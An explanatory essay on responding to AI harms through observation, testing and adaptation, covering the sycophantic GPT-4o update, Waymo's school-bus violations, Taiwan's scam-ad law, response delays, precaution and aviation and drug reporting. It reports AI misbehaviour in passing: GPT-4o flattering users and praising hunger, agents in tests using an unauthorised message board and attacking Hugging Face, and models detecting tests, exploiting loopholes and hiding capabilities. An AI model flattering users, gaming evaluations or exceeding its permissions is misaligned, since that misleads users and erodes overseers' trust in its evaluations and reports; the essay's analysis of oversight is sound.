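Suppose that 90 percent of fraudsters use one company's model, its safeguard blocks 80 percent of them, and a quarter of those blocked find a substitute. The safeguard then prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54 percent of the harm. If good open-weight models later reduce the company's share of fraudsters to 30 percent and allow 75 percent of those blocked to find a substitute, the same safeguard prevents only 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 6 percent.

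The argument is much weaker for harms that the user does not want. A parent who gets a safe dose from a repaired chatbot has no reason to look for another one that gives a dangerous dose, so *m* is close to zero. The countermeasure's effect then depends on how many people use the repaired product. Even when capabilities have spread to hundreds of developers, most of the public may still use a few chatbots, and a change to one of them can protect millions of people in a day.

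It is also weaker for the newest capabilities, which only a few companies have at first. Bernardi and colleagues accept that restrictions on the most advanced models may remain workable, and they recommend gradual release to give everyone else time to prepare. Society may need a lot of time, as they note that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood its dangers. They therefore present adaptation as an addition to safer models. The formula supports this, since a safeguard that fails in two years can still prevent a lot of fraud before then.

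### How to test a response

Bernardi and colleagues want people to measure the effect of each adaptation and then expand, change or drop it. The same applies to a change in a model or product. For the pharmacy's form, a sound test would have six steps:

1. State the suspected cause precisely enough that the result could prove it wrong. Here, the chatbot treats pounds as kilograms.
2. Choose the outcome to watch. Sick children matter most, but wrong doses are more common and therefore quicker to measure.
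3. Release the change in stages, for example to a random tenth of conversations.
4. Compare these with a baseline, the conversations in the same weeks that did not have the form.
5. Look for displaced harm, such as parents who give up on the form and guess the dose.
6. Decide in advance what would reverse the change. The chain might remove the form if more than 5 percent of parents abandon the page.

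How long the test takes depends on which outcome the chain measures. A random tenth of its 300,000 monthly conversations is 30,000. At March's rate of 6 reported cases per 100,000 conversations, the chain would expect about 2 reports from that tenth even if the form did nothing, and would have roughly a one in six chance of receiving none. A month without reports would therefore prove little. If a pharmacist instead read 1,000 answers about doses from each group and found 20 wrong doses without the form and 3 with it, the chain could be confident in that result within days.

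But an easily measured outcome can mislead. If the chatbot started answering "ask your doctor" to every question, it would give no wrong doses, but some parents would guess the dose themselves. The chain should also keep counting sick children, even if the numbers build up slowly.

Gradual release raises an ethical problem when the harm is serious, because the people who wait for the change remain at risk. If the chain already has good reason to think the form works, it should give it to everyone and test it by replaying old conversations with and without a unit. This test would not show how parents react to the form, but no child would get a wrong dose because an experiment withheld it.

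Writing down beforehand what results would lead to a countermeasure being reversed matters because the people who chose it will usually want it to have worked. If the results are bad one month, they can always find a reason to wait another month before reversing it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update within days of releasing it. The update had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

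OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the flattery worse.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. Managers had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and they released the update.

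The trial with users could hardly have caught this fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which it had also just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on the same feedback.

Users quickly noticed and posted examples of extravagant praise, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an experiment in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger. Because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations on almost any subject, people could find it without access to OpenAI's logs.

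OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This crude measure quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April OpenAI started a more complete one, restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do both because it controlled the only copies of the model and had kept the old version.

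Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or an unreliable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

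The promise to block releases addresses the decision that went wrong, since managers overruled a warning. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because they seldom learn of a release that did not happen. Neither statement gives the rate of flattery before the update, during it and after the withdrawal. The old version was presumably less sycophantic than the one OpenAI withdrew, but its level of flattery may still have been unsafe. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. A retraining experiment like the one METR proposes, but without the new reward, could confirm that explanation.

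### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

A fault in Waymo's robotaxis proved harder to fix. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin, sometimes after stopping.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software version in which it later identifies a defect |
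| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drives on too early; Waymo's own monitoring finds the event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation after media reports of a violation in Atlanta |
| 5 November | Waymo releases new software and assures the Austin school district that updates are in place |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating its cars |
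| 20 November | The district counts 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours |
| 5 December | Waymo says it will recall the software |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, opens an investigation |
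| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall fixed the fault, covering 2,895 vehicles |

The district had cameras on all its buses, but staff didn't check the footage for driverless cars until after the news from Atlanta, and its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) also lists media reports as the reason for the federal evaluation. Waymo had earlier signs of trouble from the September event, which appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and from the tickets it was receiving. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo paid each ticket on time.

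In its letter of 20 November, the Austin school district wrote that Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates, Waymo's first fix, were not working.

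Those five violations are weak evidence that the software update failed, because some of the five cars may still have had the old software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, and Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November. Waymo was wrong to reassure the district so early, but only violations after 17 November can show that the completed update failed.

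More violations followed. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the district's transport director says that two or three more violations followed the test. The district's total reached 24 by mid-January, although Education Week (2026) counts 23 before the NTSB's investigation. By early March, the district had issued 25 tickets.

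Waymo's cars probably did improve after the update, unless they were driving much less around Austin's school buses. The district's cameras recorded buses before and after the update, so the reporting rate was probably fairly steady. If schools closed for about three weeks over the holidays, the old rate would have produced about 8 violations between 17 November and mid-January. The cameras caught 5, but a count that low would occur by chance about one time in five even if the cars had not improved. By early March, the old rate would have produced about 20 violations, while the total had risen by only 6, which is very unlikely to be luck.

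The January case also revealed a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Better software for recognising buses would not prevent this if a person can wrongly override it. Waymo could have made its cars wait until the stop arms folded in, whatever the worker answered.

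Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Human drivers in Austin often break this law, and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August. Waymo said that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Testing that claim would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus, which the number of citations doesn't measure.

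The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so local authorities could not impose a pause.

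They could send tickets, but these had little effect. Pickford said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, and complained that "the Waymos were not learning". A $300 fine matters to most people, and they can change how they drive the next day. Twenty-five such fines total $7,500, which is trivial for a company that runs thousands of robotaxis, and paying them does not change the software.

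Federal regulators had more power. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had paused service, whether it had fixed the fault and whether it would file a recall. On 3 December, NHTSA (2025) sent twelve detailed requests, including one for how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a measure of exposure missing from the public debate. Failure to answer could have cost Waymo up to about $139 million. Waymo announced the recall two days after the requests were sent, although it may already have decided on it.

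Waymo finished the software update more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so the recall did not change the cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) described the fault as fixed and all the affected cars as repaired. But a recall creates a formal remedy, and regulators can later check whether it was adequate.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said its software update was complete. The public counts don't match this. In Austin, 19 of the 25 incidents came before then, and Atlanta's schools recorded only six in total. NHTSA must therefore know of other incidents, probably from Waymo. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents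 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

A majority of incidents after the update does not mean that the cars got worse, because the period after the update was much longer. The defective software was on the road for about 13 weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly 51 more weeks passed before the new query. If NHTSA's count covered the whole period and 60 of 100 incidents came after the update, the rate would have fallen from about 3 a week to 1.2. The continued incidents would still show that the remedy was incomplete. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion, and the NTSB is still investigating. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

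### Scam advertisements in Taiwan

Taiwan used the law against a different problem, online advertisements that promoted fraudulent investments with fake images of well-known people. In March 2024 the digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. About 450 of the volunteers discussed the problem online in small groups. They supported making platforms check who was behind an advertisement and share liability for the losses if they didn't.

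The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act that July. It requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers, show who paid for an advertisement and remove fraudulent ones soon after the authorities notify them. Platforms that don't comply can be fined and held liable to victims. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, identity checks are avoidance, fast removal is defence and compensation is remedy. None of these depends on which AI model made the fake, so the law still works if fraudsters switch to an open-weight model.

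Tang says fraudulent advertisements fell by more than 90 percent. This is the best-known evidence of the law's effect, and it suggests a large change on the platforms. But Tang is the policy's main advocate, and the figure compares one period with another without comparing the result to a similar country that had no such law. It also counts advertisements, not the money people lost. If fraudsters moved to private messages, advertisements could fall by 90 percent while losses barely changed. A better test would track losses by how the fraudster first reached the victim.

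There is even less evidence of the assembly's effect, since officials might have written the same rules without it. Its clearest contribution was political, because a group drawn from the public had accepted that identity checks would make it harder to advertise anonymously.

### How responses fail

A company can eliminate a harm from its own figures by driving users to a competitor. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use a chatbot that seriously harms 10 of them a year, and the company bans them. If 600 stop using chatbots and 400 move to a less careful competitor that seriously harms 30 in every 1,000 a year, then 12 teenagers are seriously harmed each year instead of 10. The first company's count would fall to zero, and only a survey of teenagers in general, including those who left, would reveal the increase.

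Attackers adapt to countermeasures. If a filter stops 90 percent of attempts to get an AI to write a scam letter, and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real fraudsters do better because they learn from each refusal. A test that uses a fixed list of old attacks will therefore overestimate how long the filter will keep working. Testers need to have people try to defeat the filter both before and after its release.

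Improving one measure can also make another worse, as happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval. A Waymo car that waits longer when unsure will pass fewer stopped school buses, but may block more streets. On 1 March 2026, a stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials said it had not significantly hindered the response. Nothing links that incident to the school-bus update, but Waymo should count blocked roads as well as passed buses before it calls an update safer.

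The easiest failure to prevent is not measuring again after the countermeasure is in place. A recall can count as complete when every car has the new software, which shows only that the company installed it. In Austin, the cameras kept recording because the district already used them to catch human drivers. The pharmacy chain has no similar source of data. Once its pharmacists believe that the form has solved the problem, they may stop asking the parents of sick children about the chatbot, and reports could fall to zero even if a new model starts giving wrong doses again. The chain could guard against this by having a named pharmacist check a sample of doses every month and after every change of model.

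## When responding after the harm is too late

People continue to get hurt while a company or regulator works out a response. The number of people hurt depends on how long the response takes and how fast the harm grows.

### Where the time goes

The delay between a fault and its remedy is the time it takes to notice the harm, report it to someone who can act, analyse the cause, design a change and put it into effect. In Austin, Waymo released its faulty software on 20 August 2025 and found the first event 33 days later. Reporting took almost no time because the company's own monitoring found the event. Analysis and design took another 44 days, and updating every car took 12, for a total of 89 days. OpenAI dealt with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users in about five days, because users noticed the fault almost at once and the company could restore the previous version instead of designing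 a new fix.

Suppose a harm occurs *H₀* times a month at the start, and growing use doubles that number every *T* months. Over a delay of *D* months, the total is:

total harm = *H₀* × (*T* / ln 2) × (2^(*D*/*T*) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. The table starts from 10 harms a month.

| Delay | Harms if use stays constant | Harms if use doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 | about 25 |
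| 6 months | 60 | about 130 |
| 12 months | 120 | about 650 |

More than half of the 650 harms happen in the last three months, so cutting the delay from 12 months to 9 would prevent about 350 of them.

The formula is accurate only if growth is steady, each use stays equally dangerous, and the countermeasure stops the harm completely. Growth usually slows as a product runs out of new users. If growth stopped after six months in this example, the total after a year would be about 370 instead of 650. But the formula underestimates the total when a developer sends a faulty update to everyone at once, because the harm jumps instead of doubling gradually. If a countermeasure only halves the harm, three more months of growth will bring the harm back to its old level.

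### How fast AI is changing

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that pace, it grows by about 75 percent in 89 days and tenfold in a year. A company that takes a year to respond to a fault may have to apply its remedy to models that can complete much longer tasks than the models it investigated could.

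The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those human times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

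Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

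Using 3.6 months as *T* in the formula would be a mistake, because harm depends on how many people use a system and how often it fails them. A chatbot may confuse pounds and kilograms less often as it becomes more capable, but a more capable agent may do more damage before anyone checks on it. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot responses to people with suicidal thoughts grew 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, a doubling time of about 16 months. At that rate, the 12-month delay in the table would lead to about 160 harms instead of 650.

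Test results can also exaggerate what AI does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the comparison relies on converting scores from a different index into task lengths, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

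AI may not speed up the response to harm as much as it speeds up other work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Investigators need judgement similar to an evaluation designer's to decide what to measure and what went wrong.

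Capability matters most when it makes a new kind of harm possible. Until a model can break into a power company's network unaided, the monthly count of such break-ins is zero, and the formula predicts that it will stay zero. Someone who watches only for harm will see nothing before the ability appears. Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities to water freezing at a certain temperature.

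### Harms that allow no second attempt

The main objection to governing by observation is that it works only if people survive the mistake and can correct it. If an AI system helped someone start a deadly pandemic, investigators could learn exactly how it happened and still be unable to undo it. A harm can also stay hidden until a remedy would be very expensive, as Collingridge warned.

Noam Kolt, in a separate article for the *Washington University Law Review*, calls such events "algorithmic black swans". The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that companies do too little about these events because competitors press them to build more capable systems and because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Lawmakers neglect them too, because conventional risk analysis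 encourages people to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. A disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening each year has about a 60 percent chance of not happening for ten years. Regulators who looked only at past harm would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. Kolt therefore wants regulators to give worst-case outcomes more weight when they compare the costs and benefits of a rule.

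### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Acting early is also risky, because the evidence for it is usually poor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The evidence is strong for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future abilities it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

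Some developers have already acted on weak evidence. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers did not require proof that a model had already done so. The decision seems reasonable given how bad a biological attack could be, but nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one.

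Kolt and colleagues argue that whether to wait or act early depends on how a harm spreads. If damage passes from one system to another, the harm from waiting can multiply, while the burden of acting early often only adds up month by month.

In a hypothetical case, a restriction on AI agents costs businesses $20 million a month, and better evidence about the danger will arrive in six months. Restricting the agents until then would cost $120 million. If the danger is real, and the damage starts at a rate of $10 million a month and grows steadily, doubling every month, waiting would cost about $909 million. Restricting the agents now is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of real danger is above about 13 percent. But if the damage stayed at $10 million a month, waiting would cost only $60 million, so it would be cheaper to wait even if the danger were certain. This calculation assumes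 that the restriction works perfectly and that the harm can be measured in money, which few people would accept for deaths.

The result suggests asking how connected a system is before deciding how cautious to be. An agent that sorts files on one isolated computer can do only limited damage while its owner gathers evidence, but one that controls part of a power grid could cause failures in hospitals and telephone networks within minutes.

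### Acting before the harm

People who defend observation reply that it can start before anyone is hurt. Near misses are the most obvious early signs. In ChatGPT's first months, Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned all answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable but were often wrong. Kolt calls this small episode a "canary in a coalmine" for wider trouble with systems that only seem competent.

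Near misses give more warning when fewer failures turn into disasters. If 1 failure in 100 becomes a disaster, there is a 90 percent chance that at least ten near misses will come first. If half of failures do, there is a 50 percent chance of no warning. The warning also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board in late May 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face still went ahead in July.

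A developer or government can also make if-then commitments, which are promises about what it will do if a model reaches a certain ability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can plan a cyberattack unaided, only vetted customers will get access. People can settle the terms before a release date or a competitor puts pressure on them, and nobody has to be harmed first.

These commitments depend on the accuracy of the measurements that trigger them. If a measurement of task length is off by a factor of 2.3, a threshold based on it could take effect more than four months too early or too late, at METR's estimated pace of progress. Outsiders may also be unable to check the measurements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping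 other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Bengio and colleagues add that companies' frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens at each threshold, and that there is little evidence of how well they work in practice.

Staged release lets the developer choose how fast exposure grows. Suppose a response takes three months and the harm starts at 10 cases a month. If use doubles every month, about 100 people will be harmed before the response arrives. If the developer slows growth so that use doubles every three months, about 43 people will be harmed.

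Staged release works well for common faults but poorly for misuse that needs only one determined person, who may be among the first users. The developer also has to keep control of the model. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request and someone leaked it online a week later. Staged release came too late to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during tests.

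Automatic suspension avoids the delay caused by analysis and design. Software stops an agent, or a whole service, when a warning sign passes a set limit, and people look for the cause afterwards. Kolt and colleagues argue more generally that automated oversight, despite its flaws, may become necessary where there are too many systems for people to keep up with.

But software can suspend only the systems its operator controls, not models that people run on their own machines. False alarms also cause unnecessary shutdowns. A monitor that checks a service every hour and is wrong once in 1,000 checks will cause about nine a year. That may be acceptable for an internal test of hacking skills, but in a hospital a sudden shutdown could hurt patients, so the staff would need another way to work while the system was off.

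Testers can check directly, before release, whether a model could do something catastrophic if someone wanted it to. Such testing is the only one of these measures that can prevent the first disaster without an earlier failure in use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous result is therefore more informative than a reassuring one, since testers who find nothing may have had too little time or access, or the model may have hidden what it can do.

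Several imperfect safeguards can together give strong protection if they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases, only 1 case in 1,000 gets past all of them, but up to 1 in 10 could if they share a weakness. For example, a model that recognises tests might also behave well during a staged release and avoid whatever sets off an automatic stop. Kolt's advice to use a portfolio of uncorrelated strategies addresses this problem. Securing a laboratory's supply of dangerous materials helps whether or not the model has deceived its testers.

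### What precaution costs

The precautionary principle, which environmental and health regulators use, often requires people who want to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. Critics object that this gives up too many of the gains from new technology.

Caution can increase the harm it is meant to prevent. If the pharmacy chain had blocked every question about doses, some parents would have guessed the dose, and more children might have fallen ill.

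A precaution can also target the wrong risk. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies design their products around legal categories, so harm moves to places that regulators watch less closely. For example, a company might split a high-risk product into parts that each fall below the threshold. Paz supports this with theory, not data, so the argument is a good reason to check a rule's effects but doesn't show that most rules fail.

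The objection is strong against broad or permanent restrictions, but much weaker against a restriction that covers one dangerous ability and expires unless regulators renew it. Even a restriction this narrow can sacrifice large benefits if that ability is also what makes the model useful. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps defenders as well as attackers.

### Which harms the method can handle

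Speed, reversibility and visibility determine how much observation can do. The table applies them to some of the cases above and a few others.

| Harm | Speed | Reversibility | Visibility | What observation can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot update that flatters users | Days | High for the product, lower for a user it has hurt | High | Lead the response |
| Robotaxis that pass school buses | Weeks to months | None if a child dies | High where buses have cameras | Lead, with limits on driving until the repair works |
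| Biased scores in hiring | Years | Partial, since lost careers are hard to restore | Low | Help only if someone runs audits or surveys |
| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Years | Low once experienced staff have gone | Low | Help if someone measures skills early |
| Agents that escape from a test | Hours | Depends on what they reach | Low at first | Support containment and automatic stops |
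| A dangerous open-weight model | Minutes to publish | None, because nobody can recall it | Low, because people use it privately | Inform the next release, not this one |
| A biological attack with AI's help | Days to weeks | None | Low until people fall ill | Find early signs; precaution has to lead |

Society can still learn from a harm that is irreversible for its victim. If a robotaxi kills a child, the city can suspend robotaxis the same day and protect other children. No similar pause is available for a pandemic or a published model. The size of the worst case therefore matters, as well as whether anyone can reverse it.

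Waiting to observe a harm before responding can be unsafe even when the harm develops slowly. If doctors gradually lose the ability to read scans without AI, no single day will look like an emergency, and training replacements could take a decade. A hospital could test its doctors without AI every year and have some of them regularly read scans without it, so that it can still rely less on AI when the test results get worse.

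For the last three rows of the table, precaution has to come first, but the developer can then use what it observes to decide whether to relax it. For example, a developer whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws could give access only to the people who maintain important software, stop any session that attacks an outside system, and review the restriction after three months. If the maintainers had repaired most of the flaws by then and tests found few new ones, the developer could admit more users. Otherwise it could keep the restriction, which it could not do if it had already published the weights.

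## Evidence from aviation and medicine

Airlines and drug regulators have collected reports of harm and near misses for decades. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether such reporting reduces harm. But regulators also approve aircraft and medicines before companies can sell them, so reports are needed only to find the problems that approval missed.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

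On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It opened in April 1976.

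NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because the FAA recognised that pilots would be less willing to trust a system run by an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the pilot with questions. They combine reports of the same event, remove anything that could identify the pilot, and destroy the original. If they see a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

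Pilots who report also get limited protection. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they broke it inadvertently, had no violation in the previous five years and reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, which suggests that aviation workers trust it. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280. NASA does not verify the reports and has no power to correct the hazards they describe.

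### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001 (General Aviation News, *NTSB*, 2026). The NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, found that there had been many earlier warnings, and its chair described them to Congress (Homendy, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026).

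Pilots filed about 18 reports a year to one voluntary programme of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems issued about 15 urgent alerts a month there. An automatic FAA system recorded helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. These figures cover different events, so they can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, but pilots clearly reported only a small share of the close encounters.

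More reports might not have prevented the collision, because the FAA already had the automatic data. Its reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the system flagged 874 events around the airport, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. Control tower staff had identified a hotspot where the aircraft later collided, but their proposals to change the helicopter charts met resistance within the FAA. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had set off alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

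The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. A regulator investigating itself might not have published that finding. But the NTSB can only recommend changes. It had long urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, and in November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate. In an NTSB simulation, this equipment first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds for the equipment they actually had.

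### How much credit reporting deserves

Flying is very safe. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year worldwide from 2020 to 2024. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports that airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025. Accident rates fell in 2025 but total deaths rose, because a few large crashes can account for much of a year's deaths.

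Nobody can say how much of this safety comes from confidential reporting. Engines, navigation, training and collision warnings improved over the same fifty years, and no comparable country flew the same aircraft without a reporting system. Reports contributed to some of the improvements, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The air charter safety group ACSF (2026) reviewed voluntary reports from business aviation and concluded that they can be used to decide where to direct attention but not to measure how much risk has changed.

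For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much accident investigation has improved safety. Investigation is also less complete than its reputation suggests. Airways reports that investigators had released final reports on only about 41 percent of fatal airline accidents from 2020 to 2024.

### From a drug report to a warning

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues trace American drug regulation to Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 people after its maker sold it without any safety tests. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before sale. It did not require drug companies to report harmful reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until 1962. Doctors and patients may also report these reactions.

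The FDA processed about 6 million reports a year, on all the products it regulates, in seven separate databases until it began moving them into a single system in March 2026. Staff regularly search the drug reports for potential signals, patterns that might indicate a new risk. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that the agency publishes these signals every quarter, before it knows whether the drug is responsible. After evaluating a signal, the FDA may do nothing, gather more data, or require a new warning or other safeguards. The drug may also be withdrawn.

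One way to find a signal is disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for all others. For example, if 20 of the FDA's 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver injury, the analysis compares that 2% with the share for all other drugs.

| | Liver injury | Other problems | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
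| All other drugs | *c* = 5,000 | *d* = 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of liver reports for the new drug by the share for the others:

[*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

*Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate*, an analysis of a drug for high potassium, uses common thresholds for a signal: at least 3 reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. A chi-squared value that high makes chance an unlikely explanation. The new drug's value is about 45, so it easily qualifies.

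The table counts reports, not patients, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver injury. If a lawsuit prompted 20 more people to report old liver injuries, the ratio would rise to nearly 8 even though the drug was no more dangerous. If 1,000 more patients reported nausea instead, the ratio would fall to 2. The method is useful because it doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug, but someone still has to investigate each signal.

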